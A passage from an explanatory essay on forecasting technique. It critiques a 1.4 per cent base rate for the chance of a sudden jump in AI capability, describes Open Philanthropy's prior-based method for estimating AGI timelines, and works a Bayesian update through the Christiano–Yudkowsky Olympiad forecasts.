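| Class | New records in the 38 measures that AI Impacts studied: 1.4% |
| Ratio | 3, for the human precedent |
| Result | 4% |
| What would change it | AI masters one science years before the others (lower); a new method suddenly makes the leading systems look weak at learning new subjects (higher) |

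The 1.4 per cent base rate is probably too low, because it covers only jumps of at least a hundred years, mostly in slow-moving fields, while the event being forecast is a jump of two years in a very fast one. The forecaster should look for a better base rate, perhaps from the history of computing.

Open Philanthropy set out its assumptions in this way for a different question, the date of AGI. Its method uses a start date for serious research, a definition of one attempt (such as a year of work), the chance of success on the first attempt, and a number that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simplest version, a chance of 1 in 300 in the first year falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years without success. A critic who thinks serious research began later can change the start date and see how much the estimate changes.

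The last row of the table is more useful with probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gives AI a 60 per cent chance of mastering one science years before the others if the first AGI is a small step, and a 20 per cent chance if it is a large jump. Seeing this happen would then cut her estimate of the chance of a large jump from 4 per cent to 1.4 per cent. She should choose both numbers before she knows the result, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a favourite theory had predicted it. Christiano and Yudkowsky did roughly this with their forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad, so it was possible in 2025 to say that an AI gold medal had been at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's.
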